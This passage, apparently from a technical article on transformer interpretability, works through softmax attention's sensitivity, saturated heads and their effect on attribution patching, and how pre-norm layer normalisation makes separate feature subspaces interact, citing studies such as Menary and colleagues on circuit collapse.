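Each term in the attention score pairs a feature at the query position with a feature at the position being scored, and is zero if either is absent. The feature "is a fruit" on an earlier token can raise that token's score only if the query position has a feature that the QK matrix pairs with it, such as "looking for a fruit".

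Softmax then exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product:

$$e^{s_{ij}} = \prod_{m,n} e^{\,z_{im} G_{mn} z_{jn}}$$

A pair of features that adds 2 to a position's score multiplies its weight relative to every other position by $e^2$, or about 7.4. How much the weight itself changes depends on all the other features. Take a head with two positions, one of which has a score of 0. The table shows what adding 2 to the other position's score does to its weight:

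| Score from all other features | Weight before | Weight after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

So any feature that moves the score by 6 in either direction almost switches off this pair's influence.

The log-odds between two positions do stay linear. The sum in the denominator of softmax cancels when we divide one weight by another, so for fixed keys

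$$\log \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{il}} = \frac{q_i^\top (k_j - k_l)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The softmax denominator also cancels in the log-odds of two next tokens, so these log-odds are linear in the final vector. But an attention head averages its values using the attention weights, which are a nonlinear function of the log-odds between them.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use the bilinear form of the score to find which features make a head attend to a token. (This is a different Lee from the first author of the survey on the linear representation hypothesis.) For each query, they take two keys that differ in one feature, where only one key matches the query on that feature. They average the matrix $q k^\top$ over many examples of each case and subtract one average from the other, which cancels whatever the two cases share.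 The singular value decomposition of the difference gives the subspaces of queries and keys through which the head compares that feature.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues first tested the method on single heads trained to find one of 16 items by matching two hidden variables. It recovered the number of dimensions of each variable as long as the head was large enough for both. Swapping both variables' coordinates between the attended key and another key moved all the attention to the other position. In heads that were too small for both variables, components of different variables interacted in $G$. The researchers suggest that the winner-takes-all behaviour of softmax makes this compression possible. That is plausible, because small stray terms in the scores hardly affect the weights once one position scores well above the rest.

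They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. Some of its heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Five categories, such as fruits and animals, each took up one dimension. Swapping keys' coordinates in this five-dimensional subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention from, say, a fruit to an animal. In prompts that placed nine objects in nine boxes, some heads found the right box using both the object's identity and its place in the order. Swapping either feature alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

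Attention scores are linear in the query, so Lee, Belinkov and colleagues could split each score exactly into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. If the subspaces overlap, the split depends on which part they remove first. The attention weights cannot be split this way, because the exponentials of the parts multiply. Softmax can also obscure part of the score. In one prompt, the head gave one wrong box a high score for order and another a high score for identity, which would have been easy to miss in the weights alone.

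### The response to a small change

Adding the same number $c$ to every score leaves the attention pattern unchanged. Dropping the index of the query position,

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_l e^{s_l + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_l e^{s_l}} = a_j$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a feature that raises every position's score by 100 doesn't change the attention weights. A bias on the keys also has no effect in a head without rotary position encoding, because it adds the same amount, the dot product of the query and the bias, to every score.

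To find the Jacobian of softmax, take the logarithm of a weight and differentiate:

$$\log a_j = s_j - \log \sum_l e^{s_l}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log a_j}{\partial s_l} = \mathbb{1}[j = l] - a_l$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[j=l]$ is 1 when $j = l$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $a_j$ gives the derivative of the weight itself, and collecting these derivatives in a matrix gives

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s} = \mathrm{diag}(a) - a a^\top$$

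Multiplying this matrix by a vector of ones gives $a - a = 0$, which is the same shift invariance again.

Now change the query by a small amount $\delta q$. The score of position $j$ changes by $k_j^\top \delta q / \sqrt{d_h}$. Let $\bar{k} = \sum_j a_j k_j$ and $\bar{v} = \sum_j a_j v_j$ be the averages of the keys and values under the attention pattern, so that $\bar{v}$ is the head's output before $W_O$. Applying the Jacobian and then averaging the values gives

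$$\delta \bar{v} \approx \sum_j a_j v_j \frac{(k_j - \bar{k})^\top \delta q}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \Big[ \sum_j a_j (v_j - \bar{v})(k_j - \bar{k})^\top \Big]\, \delta q$$

The last step subtracts $\bar{v}$ from each value, which changes nothing because the weighted deviations of the keys sum to zero. The matrix in brackets is the covariance of the values and keys, with each position weighted by the attention it receives.

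So a head responds to a small change in its query only if the keys and values of the tokens it attends to vary together. It doesn't respond if one position has all the attention weight. It also doesn't respond if the attended tokens all have the same key or all have the same value, however evenly it spreads its attention.

In the four-dimensional example, $A$ has key and value 1 and $B$ has key and value $-1$, so the covariance is the variance of a number that equals 1 with probability $a_A$ and $-1$ with probability $a_B$. Its mean is $\tanh(q)$, so its variance is $1 - \tanh^2(q)$, which is the derivative of $\tanh(q)$.

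How small the change has to be follows from the exact formula for the new weights. If the scores change by $\delta s_j$, then

$$a_j' = \frac{a_j\, e^{\delta s_j}}{\sum_l a_l\, e^{\delta s_l}}$$

Let $u_j$ be the amount by which $\delta s_j$ exceeds the weighted average of the changes. Expanding the exponentials gives

$$\frac{a_j'}{a_j} = 1 + u_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u_j^2 - \textstyle\sum_l a_l u_l^2\big) + \cdots$$

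The Jacobian keeps only $1 + u_j$, so it is accurate when the score changes differ across positions by much less than 1. If every $|u_j|$ is at most 0.2, the neglected terms change each weight by at most about 2% of its value. In the example, raising $q$ from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by 0.039, while the Jacobian predicts 0.042. Raising $q$ from 1 to 2 changes the output by 0.202, while the Jacobian predicts 0.420.

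A change to a source token is more complicated because it can affect both the token's value and its key. If only the token at position $p$ changes,

$$\delta \bar{v} \approx a_p\, \delta v_p + a_p (v_p - \bar{v})\, \delta s_p$$

The first term is the effect of the new value under the old attention pattern, and the second is the effect of attending to that token more or less.

The two terms can have opposite signs. With $q$ still 1, adding $(2, 2, 0, 0)$ to $B$ turns it into $A$. The normalisation scale is 1 for both tokens, so we treat it as 1 in between. The value and the score at this position both rise by 2. The first term is $0.119 \times 2 = 0.24$ and the second is $0.119 \times (-1 - 0.762) \times 2 = -0.42$. The Jacobian therefore predicts that the output falls by 0.18, but it rises by 0.24, from 0.762 to 1.

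The prediction has the right sign for the first small part of the change, when the head starts to attend more to a token whose value is still negative. By the end, both values are 1, so the head's output no longer depends on which token it attends to.

### Diffuse, intermediate and saturated patterns

The slope of $\tanh$ shows how the response depends on the pattern. Here are the weight on $A$, the output and the slope for three values of $q$:

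| $q$ | Weight on $A$ | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.0997 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 0.0013 |

At $q = 0.1$ the attention pattern is diffuse, meaning that the weights are almost equal. The output is almost the same as $q$, so the response is nearly linear. At $q = 4$ the attention is saturated, meaning that one position receives nearly all the weight, and small changes in the query barely change the output. At $q = 1$ the pattern is intermediate. The output still responds to $q$, but the slope changes quickly, so a slope measured at one point is accurate only close to that point.

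Moving $q$ from 4 to $-4$ moves the attention from $A$ to $B$ and changes the output by $-2.00$. The slope at 4 predicts a change of $-0.01$, which is too small by a factor of nearly 200. Yet a saturated head looks very linear under small perturbations, because its output is close to the value of one token, which is a linear function of that token's normalised vector. This remains true until another position's score comes close to that token's.

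The lead in score required for attention to saturate grows with the number of competing positions. With two positions, a lead of 4.6 gives a weight of 0.99. With 1,000 positions, if the other 999 scores are tied, a weight of 0.99 requires a lead of 11.5, and a lead of 6.9 gives a weight of only about 0.5.

Theoretical work sometimes uses "saturated attention" more broadly. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) defines it as the limit of attention as the network's weights grow without bound. In that limit, a head divides its attention evenly among the positions that tie for the highest score.

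An attention pattern with tied scores responds more strongly to changes in the query than one dominated by a single token. If we multiply $W_K$ in the example by $\lambda$, the output becomes $\tanh(\lambda q)$. As $\lambda$ grows, the slope approaches zero everywhere except at the tie, $q = 0$, where it is $\lambda$. A head with large scores is therefore very sensitive near a tie, where even the noise from normalisation can change which token it attends to.

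### Linear attention as an approximation

If all the scores are close to zero, we can replace $e^s$ with $1 + s$. With $N$ positions and $\bar{s}$ for the plain average of the scores, the weights and output become

$$a_j \approx \frac{1}{N}(1 + s_j - \bar{s}), \qquad \sum_j a_j v_j \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_j v_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (s_j - \bar{s})\, v_j$$

**Linear attention** is a variant of attention that leaves softmax out and uses the scores themselves as weights:

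$$\sum_j s_j v_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \Big[\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big] q$$

For fixed keys and values, linear attention multiplies the query by a single matrix. It isn't linear in the input as a whole, because the query, keys and values all depend on the input, so doubling every normalised vector multiplies the output by eight. Linear attention also lacks shift invariance, since adding $c$ to every score adds $c \sum_j v_j$ to the output. The near-zero expansion of softmax keeps the invariance by subtracting the mean score $\bar{s}$.

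The expansion around zero scores approximates the head's whole output when the scores are nearly equal. The Jacobian expands around the current attention pattern, so it works from any pattern, but only for small changes. In the example, the expansion around zero is $\tanh(q) \approx q$, and the expansion around $q = 1$ is $\tanh(q) \approx 0.762 + 0.420\,(q - 1)$. At $q = 1.1$, the first gives 1.1 and the second gives 0.804, while the true output is 0.800.

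Researchers became interested in the expansion around zero through a toy version of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input. The input lists pairs $(x_\ell, y_\ell)$ in which $y_\ell$ is a linear function of $x_\ell$, possibly with noise, followed by a new $x_q$, and the model has to predict the matching $y_q$. Someone fitting a linear model to the $L$ pairs by gradient descent, starting from zero weights, would predict the following after one step of size $\eta$:

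$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{\eta}{L} \sum_\ell (x_\ell^\top x_q)\, y_\ell$$

Linear attention computes exactly this sum if the vectors $x$ serve as queries and keys and the numbers $y$ serve as values.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, asked whether softmax attention can do the same. They expand softmax around zero scores and conclude that, at best, it adds an offset to linear attention. In the formula above, the offset comes from the 1 and the $\bar{s}$ in the weights. A second head can remove most of it. Give two heads the same values but opposite scores, and subtract one head's weights from the other's:

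$$\frac{1}{N}(1 + s_j - \bar{s}) - \frac{1}{N}(1 - s_j + \bar{s}) = \frac{2}{N}(s_j - \bar{s})$$

The 1s cancel, as do all the even-order terms that the approximation left out. In their experiments, a single softmax head could not match one step of gradient descent. Two heads came much closer, but not as close as linear attention. The weights of the trained pair showed the predicted cancellation. Each QK matrix, scaled by the strength of its head's output, was approximately diagonal. The off-diagonal entries of one scaled matrix were almost exactly the negatives of the other's, so their sum was diagonal.

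### Which regime trained heads occupy

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, measured how large the scores become when a softmax layer learns this regression task. They used 40 examples with five-dimensional $x_\ell$, and trained layers with different numbers of heads from random starting weights. Every head ended up with a simple form. Its score for example $\ell$ was a constant $\omega$ times $x_\ell^\top x_q$, and its contribution to the prediction was a constant $\mu$ times the attention-weighted average of the $y_\ell$. These were the approximate sizes of the constants:

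| Layer | $\omega$ | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.5 and −3.5 |

For a typical $x_q$, the dot products $x_\ell^\top x_q$ have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the single head and 0.3 in each head of the pair. The linear approximation requires scores that differ by much less than 1, so the pair is close to the linear regime and the single head is well outside it.

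The constants also fit the expansion. For small scores, the two heads together compute $2\mu\omega$ times the average of $(x_\ell^\top x_q - \overline{x^\top x_q})\, y_\ell$, where the bar is the average over the examples. Here $2 \times 3.5 \times 0.13 = 0.91$, so apart from the subtracted average, this is close to a gradient step with $\eta = 0.91$. He and colleagues describe the trained model as approximating a "debiased" version of gradient descent. A layer with four heads learned nearly the same predictor. One of its heads had no effect, and two heads of the same sign together did what one head does in the two-head layer.

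A single head can't use the same solution. If its scores were small, it would need a large $\mu$ to produce predictions of the right size, but that would also magnify the plain average of the $y_\ell$, with no other head to cancel it. Instead, it learns to predict a weighted average of the $y_\ell$ that favours the examples most similar to $x_q$.

Even near the linear regime, softmax attention weights always sum to 1, so He and colleagues could run the trained softmax models on longer inputs without adjustment. Linear attention instead needs an explicit factor that depends on the number of examples.

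Deeper networks can use both regimes at once. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained softmax transformers with MLPs and LayerNorm to predict the next vector in sequences from linear dynamical systems. Each vector in such a sequence is roughly a fixed matrix times the previous one. They then replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first hardly changed the prediction error.

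The first layer of a seven-layer model behaved very differently, attending almost entirely to the current and previous positions whatever the input was. This let it combine consecutive vectors into one token, which the later layers needed to learn the rule connecting them. Linear attention is poor at imitating attention this sharply focused on one or two positions.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues contrast their later layers with induction heads, which are found in language models and look for an earlier passage similar to the current one, then copy what came next. An induction head needs large scores so that softmax picks out the best match. On their task, averaging over similar examples in this way worked less well as the dimension grew, while fitting a linear rule by least squares did not deteriorate.

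So near-linear attention works well on their task, while predicting language often depends on finding one particular token. I expect language models to have more saturated heads than these networks do, but we can't tell how many from a toy regression task. The replacement test is also limited, as any fit on ordinary inputs is, because a linear layer that reproduces the outputs on those inputs may respond differently to an edit.

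### Gradient-based attribution at saturated heads

Methods that use gradients to estimate which components matter give more direct evidence that language models have saturated heads. Activation patching measures a component's importance by replacing its activation with one from another prompt, which requires a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

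Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate. If a component has activation $n$ on the original prompt and $n'$ on the other, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss, then

$$\text{effect} \approx (n' - n)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component.

The estimate fails when a query or key feeds into a saturated softmax. In the four-dimensional example, let $\mathcal{L}$ be the head's output, with $q = 4$ in the original prompt and $q = -4$ in the other. The estimated change is $-8 \times 0.0013 = -0.01$, so the query seems not to matter, but replacing it changes the output by $-2.00$.

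Overestimates, like the earlier one for an edit that starts from $q = 0$, do less harm than underestimates, because researchers usually check the highest-ranked components by actually patching them. They catch inflated estimates this way, but miss important components that the estimates rank near the bottom.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and approximating only the later steps linearly. They compute the new attention weights from the new query and the old keys, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. In the example, the weights change by $-0.9993$ for $A$ and $0.9993$ for $B$. The gradient of the output with respect to these weights is the two values, 1 and $-1$, so the estimate is $-2.00$. The estimate is exact here because a head's output is linear in its attention weights.

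Correcting a key is similar, except that a patch to one key changes only one score at each query position. With the other scores fixed, the weight on that position is a sigmoid function of its score:

$$a_p' = \frac{a_p\, e^{\delta s_p}}{1 - a_p + a_p\, e^{\delta s_p}}$$

The remaining weights all shrink or grow by the same factor. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

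They tested this on the language model Pythia-12B, using prompts that named Barcelona or Beijing and asked for the country. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. For many of these, actually patching them changed an attention weight substantially, as expected if saturation had caused the error. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement in the rankings.

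The other common source of misses was cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimated total far too small. Softmax contributes to such errors even when the head that reads the component isn't saturated. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

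Gradient estimates are still useful despite these failures. Even without the corrections, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any other method tested, including several that patch groups of components together. However, the softmax correction covers only the head that reads the patched query or key directly. If the change passes through another saturated head in a later layer, the estimate still relies on that head's gradient.

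Later work found a related problem in methods that learn which part of an activation to patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* mainly studies distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in activation space so that copying the component along it from another input changes the model's answer. At the last layer's output at the final position, which no attention layer reads, a first-order formula predicted the largest effect any single direction could have on tasks with two possible answers, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model.

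The first-order theory was much less reliable inside the network. At 4,894 of the 18,221 sites the paper covers in six small models, at least one of three trained directions had a larger effect than the predicted maximum, mostly through attention.

A position with a small attention weight $\alpha$ gets a large share of the attention only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.001$, a rise of 6.9 brings the weight to 0.5, whereas the linear approximation from the Jacobian gives an increase of only 0.007.

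A learned direction can produce such a rise even when copying the whole activation would not. Suppose $q = 4$ and the other input would change the token $B = (-1, -1, 1, 1)$, whose weight is 0.0003, by $(0, 4, 0, 0)$. The head's key depends only on the first coordinate, so copying the whole change leaves the weight small (about 0.002 after RMSNorm). The component of the change along the diagonal direction $(1, 1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is $(2, 2, 0, 0)$, and adding only this component to $B$ gives $A$. The key then rises from $-1$ to 1 and the weight from 0.0003 to 0.5, even though the other input would not have changed the first coordinate.

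The measurements suggest that this happens often in practice. Across all sites, patching along a trained direction usually had a larger effect than copying the whole activation. When *Whose Effect Is It?* repeated the patches with every later attention pattern held at its original values, 58% of the total excess effect disappeared.

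## How layer normalisation makes separate subspaces interact

The previous section took the normalised vectors as given, but each one is a residual-stream vector divided by a scale that depends on all of its coordinates. A feature can therefore change what a head reads even if the head's matrices map the feature's direction to zero.

### Projection and rescaling

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to $\mathbf{1} = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$. The centred vector has length $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, so dividing it by $\sigma$ puts it on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ in $d-1$ dimensions. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias moves its centre. RMSNorm omits the projection, so its sphere is in all $d$ dimensions.

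*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes that only the division in layer normalisation is nonlinear, so neighbouring weights can absorb the other steps, leaving one input-dependent number per position, $1/\sigma(x)$. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) moves the centring into earlier linear layers, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm without changing what the model computes. We can therefore use RMSNorm for most of the algebra.

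Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, study what each step of layer normalisation does for the attention layer that follows. They fold the QK matrix into the query, so each attention score is the dot product of a query and a normalised vector.

The projection makes it easy to attend to every position equally. All the normalised vectors are perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$, so a query parallel to $\mathbf{1}$ gives them all the same score, zero. Brody and colleagues tested this with a one-layer, eight-dimensional transformer trained to find the most frequent token in a sequence, which requires averaging over all positions. Training turned the queries towards $\mathbf{1}$ when the model included the projection. A model without the projection also learned the task but needed three times as many steps.

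The rescaling ensures that, for each position, some query gives it the highest score. If one vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them), its score is a weighted average of theirs for every query, so no query can score it above all the others. Vectors of equal length avoid this, because each has a larger dot product with itself than with any other. In a four-layer language model with $d = 8$, between 32% and 51% of the vectors in each layer were unselectable in this sense without rescaling, and none were with it.

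The guarantee assumes that the query can vary in all $d$ dimensions, but a real head's query has only $d_h$. In the four-dimensional example, a token with the normalised vector $(0, 0, 1.41, 1.41)$ has a key of 0. Its score always lies between those of $A$ and $B$, so this head can never give it more attention than both. Brody and colleagues also found both effects less evident in larger models. They suggest that a high-dimensional vector rarely lies inside the convex hull of the others, and that large models learn other ways to average.

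### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

For RMSNorm without gain, the output is $x / r(x)$ with $r(x)^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 / d$. Differentiating the scale gives $\partial r / \partial x = x^\top / (d\,r)$, and the quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac{x}{r} \;=\; \frac{1}{r}\,I - \frac{x x^\top}{d\,r^3} \;=\; \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right)$$

The matrix in brackets is the projection that removes the component along $x$. A small change therefore loses its component along the current vector, and RMSNorm divides the rest by $r$. With a gain, $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ multiplies the whole expression from the left. LayerNorm's Jacobian has the same form but also removes the component along $\mathbf{1}$:

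$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d} - \frac{c\,c^\top}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\right), \qquad c = x - \mu$$

Because of the factor $1/r$, an edit of fixed size has a tenth of the effect on a vector ten times as long.

The component along $x$ is missing because doubling $x$ doesn't change $x / r(x)$. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) show in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that, as a consequence, if normalisation comes just before the unembedding, the gradient of any loss with respect to the final vector is perpendicular to that vector, so the model can't lower its loss by making the vector longer. Without that last normalisation, making the vector longer lowers the usual loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, because larger logits make the prediction more confident.

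At $A = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ in our example, $r = 1$ and the Jacobian is

$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the third coordinate by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises the normalised third coordinate by $\tfrac{3}{4}\epsilon$ and lowers each of the others by $\tfrac{1}{4}\epsilon$. In general, a small change $\epsilon$ to coordinate $m$ changes another normalised coordinate $k$ by $-\epsilon\, x_k x_m / (r \lVert x \rVert^2)$. The interaction disappears to first order only if one of the two coordinates is zero.

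### A coordinate that the head does not read

The head in the example takes its key from the first coordinate and its value from the second. Neither $W_K$ nor $W_V$ reads the third. The table gives the head's output at $q = 1$ after various changes to token $A$, with $B$ and the query unchanged:

| Change to $A$ | New length | Key and value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.762 |
| $2.606$ along coordinate 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.226 |
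| $0.4$ along coordinate 3 | 2.23 | 0.898 | 0.651 |
| $0.4$ along $(0, 0, 1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 2.04 | 0.981 | 0.740 |
| $-2$ along coordinate 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.762 |

Adding 2.606 doubles the token's length, since $1 + 1 + 3.606^2 + 1 = 16$. RMSNorm then divides by 2 instead of 1, which halves the key and the value. With the old attention weights of 0.881 and 0.119, the smaller value alone would lower the output to 0.321. The smaller key also reduces the weight on $A$ to 0.818, lowering the output to 0.226.

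The two changes of size 0.4 have different effects because only one of them has a component along $A$. For any change $\delta$,

$$\frac{\lVert x + \delta \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} = 1 + \frac{2\,x^\top \delta}{\lVert x \rVert^2} + \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

The middle term is the first-order effect and the last is the second-order effect. For a change along coordinate 3, these terms are 0.2 and 0.04. For a change along $(0, 0, 1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is perpendicular to $A$, they are 0 and 0.04. Both changes lengthen the vector and lower the output. Making each change ten times smaller reduces the drop in output from 0.111 to 0.011 along coordinate 3, and from 0.021 to 0.0002 along the perpendicular direction.

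The Jacobian includes only the first-order effect. For the change of 0.4 along coordinate 3, it predicts a fall of 0.109, which is close to the true 0.111. For the change of 2.606, it predicts that the output falls to 0.051, well below the true 0.226. For the perpendicular change, it predicts no effect.

In a large model, a randomly chosen direction is nearly perpendicular to the stream, so the second-order effect can matter more than the first-order one. With $d = 4096$ and an edit a tenth as long as the stream, the squared term is 0.01 and the cross term is typically about 0.003. The edit shrinks everything else at that position by about half a percent, which would barely affect most heads. But a steering vector as long as the stream and perpendicular to it shrinks everything else by 29%.

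If a head's matrix maps $\delta$ to zero, adding $\delta$ can change the length of the head's query, key or value but not its direction. The length changes by the same factor for every head in the layer that reads this position, because the heads share one normalisation scale.

### When subspaces stay separate

In the last row of the table, flipping the third coordinate from 1 to $-1$ is a large change, but it keeps the length at 2, so the key and value stay the same. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, work out when a network can represent all its features so that changing any one of them keeps the length the same.

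They consider heads whose attention should depend on only part of the information in the stream. For example, a head that attends to the previous token needs to compare positions, and its pattern shouldn't change when the words do. They call an independent subspace that can fully determine an attention pattern a semantic subspace. Without normalisation, heads can read different semantic subspaces separately as long as the subspaces are linearly independent. With pre-norm, their theorem shows that each subspace's part of the vector must also have a fixed length and different subspaces must be orthogonal, so the features must lie on orthogonal spheres.

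The argument is short if the vector is just a sum $a + b$, where one head should respond only to $a$ and another only to $b$. Both heads receive their inputs divided by $\lVert a + b \rVert$. The first head's scores must not change with $b$, and the second's must not change with $a$, so this length has to be constant. Now take two possible values of each part. All four combinations have the same length, so

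$$\lVert a + b \rVert^2 - \lVert a' + b \rVert^2 - \lVert a + b' \rVert^2 + \lVert a' + b' \rVert^2 = 2\,(a - a')^\top (b - b') = 0$$

The directions in which $a$ varies are therefore perpendicular to those in which $b$ varies. Holding $b$ fixed then forces $a$ onto a sphere, and the same goes for $b$. (The sphere's centre is the origin once we assign any constant offset to the right part.)

The coordinates of $A$ and $B$ satisfy the condition in its simplest form. Each coordinate is $1$ or $-1$, the two points of a zero-dimensional sphere, and the four axes are perpendicular. A feature with a continuous range of values along a single direction can't satisfy it, because its length varies with its value. Fixing the length also removes one degree of freedom from each subspace. Five dimensions can hold an ordinary sphere, which needs three, and a circle, which needs two, but not two ordinary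 spheres.

The general proof also allows for other components in the vector, but it treats each term of the squared length as constant on its own. This seems too strong, because one component could compensate for the others. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ each take the values 0, 1 and 2 in the first two coordinates, and a third coordinate holds $\sqrt{9 - a^2 - b^2}$. The total length is then always 3, so separate heads can read $a$ and $b$ without interference even though neither has a fixed length. Pre-norm strictly requires only a constant total length. Orthogonal spheres provide this if nothing else in the vector compensates for changes in the features' lengths, but a single extra coordinate could compensate for many features at once.

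### Circuit collapse

If the length of the vector being normalised varies between inputs, features interfere by rescaling queries, keys and values. In a saturated head, rescaling the keys can change which position scores highest, because each position's key has its own factor, but rescaling the query can't, because it multiplies all of that query's scores by the same factor.

Let position $t$ have the highest score, and let interference multiply its key by $1 + \kappa_t$ and the key at position $j$ by $1 + \kappa_j$. If both scores are positive, $j$ overtakes $t$ when

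$$s_t\,(1 + \kappa_t) < s_j\,(1 + \kappa_j)$$

Menary and colleagues call such a switch "circuit collapse". Scaling up all the head's scores makes it more saturated but doesn't prevent this, since the scale cancels from the inequality. For example, with $q = 100$ and keys of 1 and 0.9, the scores are 100 and 90, and the first position has over 99.99% of the weight. If an unread feature makes that position's vector 12% longer, its score falls to 89.3 and its weight to 33%. The scores of two tokens like $A$ and $B$ can't change order this way, because they have opposite signs and multiplying by a positive factor changes neither sign.

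A head can tolerate more interference when its keys are better separated. If all keys start with the same length and the query points along the best one, a key 17 degrees away scores higher than the best key once layer normalisation makes it about 4.6% longer.

To see how large these effects might be, they trained transformers on sums such as 453+16+17−(−846), written one character at a time. The main model had 10 layers, 12 heads per layer and a 512-dimensional stream, and predicted 91.4% of answer tokens correctly. They measured the lengths of the vectors before normalisation, weighted each by the attention a head gave it, and left out the token that begins each sequence. About 90% of this distribution lay within 20% of the median. Across two variants of the model, the range was closer to 30%.

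These figures give only an upper limit on the interference, because some of the variation in length may come from the feature that a head is meant to read.

They then multiplied the lengths of queries, keys and values by random noise. An attention pattern counted as sparse if at least 95% of its weight was on one position. In the main model, 11% noise made 1% of sparse patterns switch to another position, but it took 17% noise for 1% of patterns to switch from one sparse pattern to another. The two variants reached the 1% rate for switching position at 7.5% and 5.5% noise.

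Adding 1% noise to all the vectors in every layer reduced accuracy by at least 10%. When they added 1% noise to the queries and keys alone, most of the damage came through heads with more diffuse attention patterns, rather than sparse heads. This is consistent with the derivative of softmax, which approaches zero at saturation, but they point out that diffuse patterns might instead be more common or more important to the model.

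The noise was independent for each vector, whereas real interference depends on the text and applies the same factor for every head that reads a given position. Menary and colleagues never observed interference between two identified features, and they expect a fully trained model to have learned to manage it on familiar inputs. We also can't infer from a small arithmetic model how often saturated heads switch position in a large language model.

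### Normalising the query and key instead

One remedy is to normalise after the head's matrices have selected what they need. Some transformers already normalise each head's query and key in addition to the usual pre-norm. If both steps use RMSNorm, the first scale cancels from the scores:

$$\frac{W_K x / r(x)}{\lVert W_K x / r(x) \rVert} = \frac{W_K x}{\lVert W_K x \rVert}$$

An unread feature can then no longer affect the attention pattern by changing the length of the vector at its position, but it still affects the value. In the example, adding 2.606 to the third coordinate of $A$ would leave the weights at 0.881 and 0.119 but halve the value, giving the 0.321 calculated earlier. Features that the head reads now interact in a new way, because they all contribute to the length of the query or key.

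Menary and colleagues tested a more radical version that drops pre-norm from the attention layers and normalises queries, keys and values. In theory its subspaces need only be linearly independent, as they would without normalisation. Vector lengths did vary more in the trained model, as the theory allows. But accuracy did not improve:

| Test sums | Pre-norm | Normalised queries, keys and values |
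|---|---|---|
| Same numbers of terms as in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| An intermediate number of terms | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| More terms | 66.7% | 46.8% |

The alternative model also used sharply focused attention much less often. So removing one source of interference did not help this model generalise, and the restriction on lengths may even be useful. The comparison is weak evidence about current language models that normalise queries and keys, because they usually don't normalise the values and are trained on very different data.

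### Direction against magnitude

If blocks have no direct access to the length of their input, we would expect rotating a vector to do more harm than rescaling it. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the two edits in Pythia-410M, a language model with LayerNorm. They rescaled each vector or rotated it in a random direction, with the amounts chosen so that both edits moved it the same distance. They did this at every position in eight consecutive middle layers, where vectors typically had lengths of 15 to 25.

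| Distance | Rise in loss, rescaling | Rise in loss, rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

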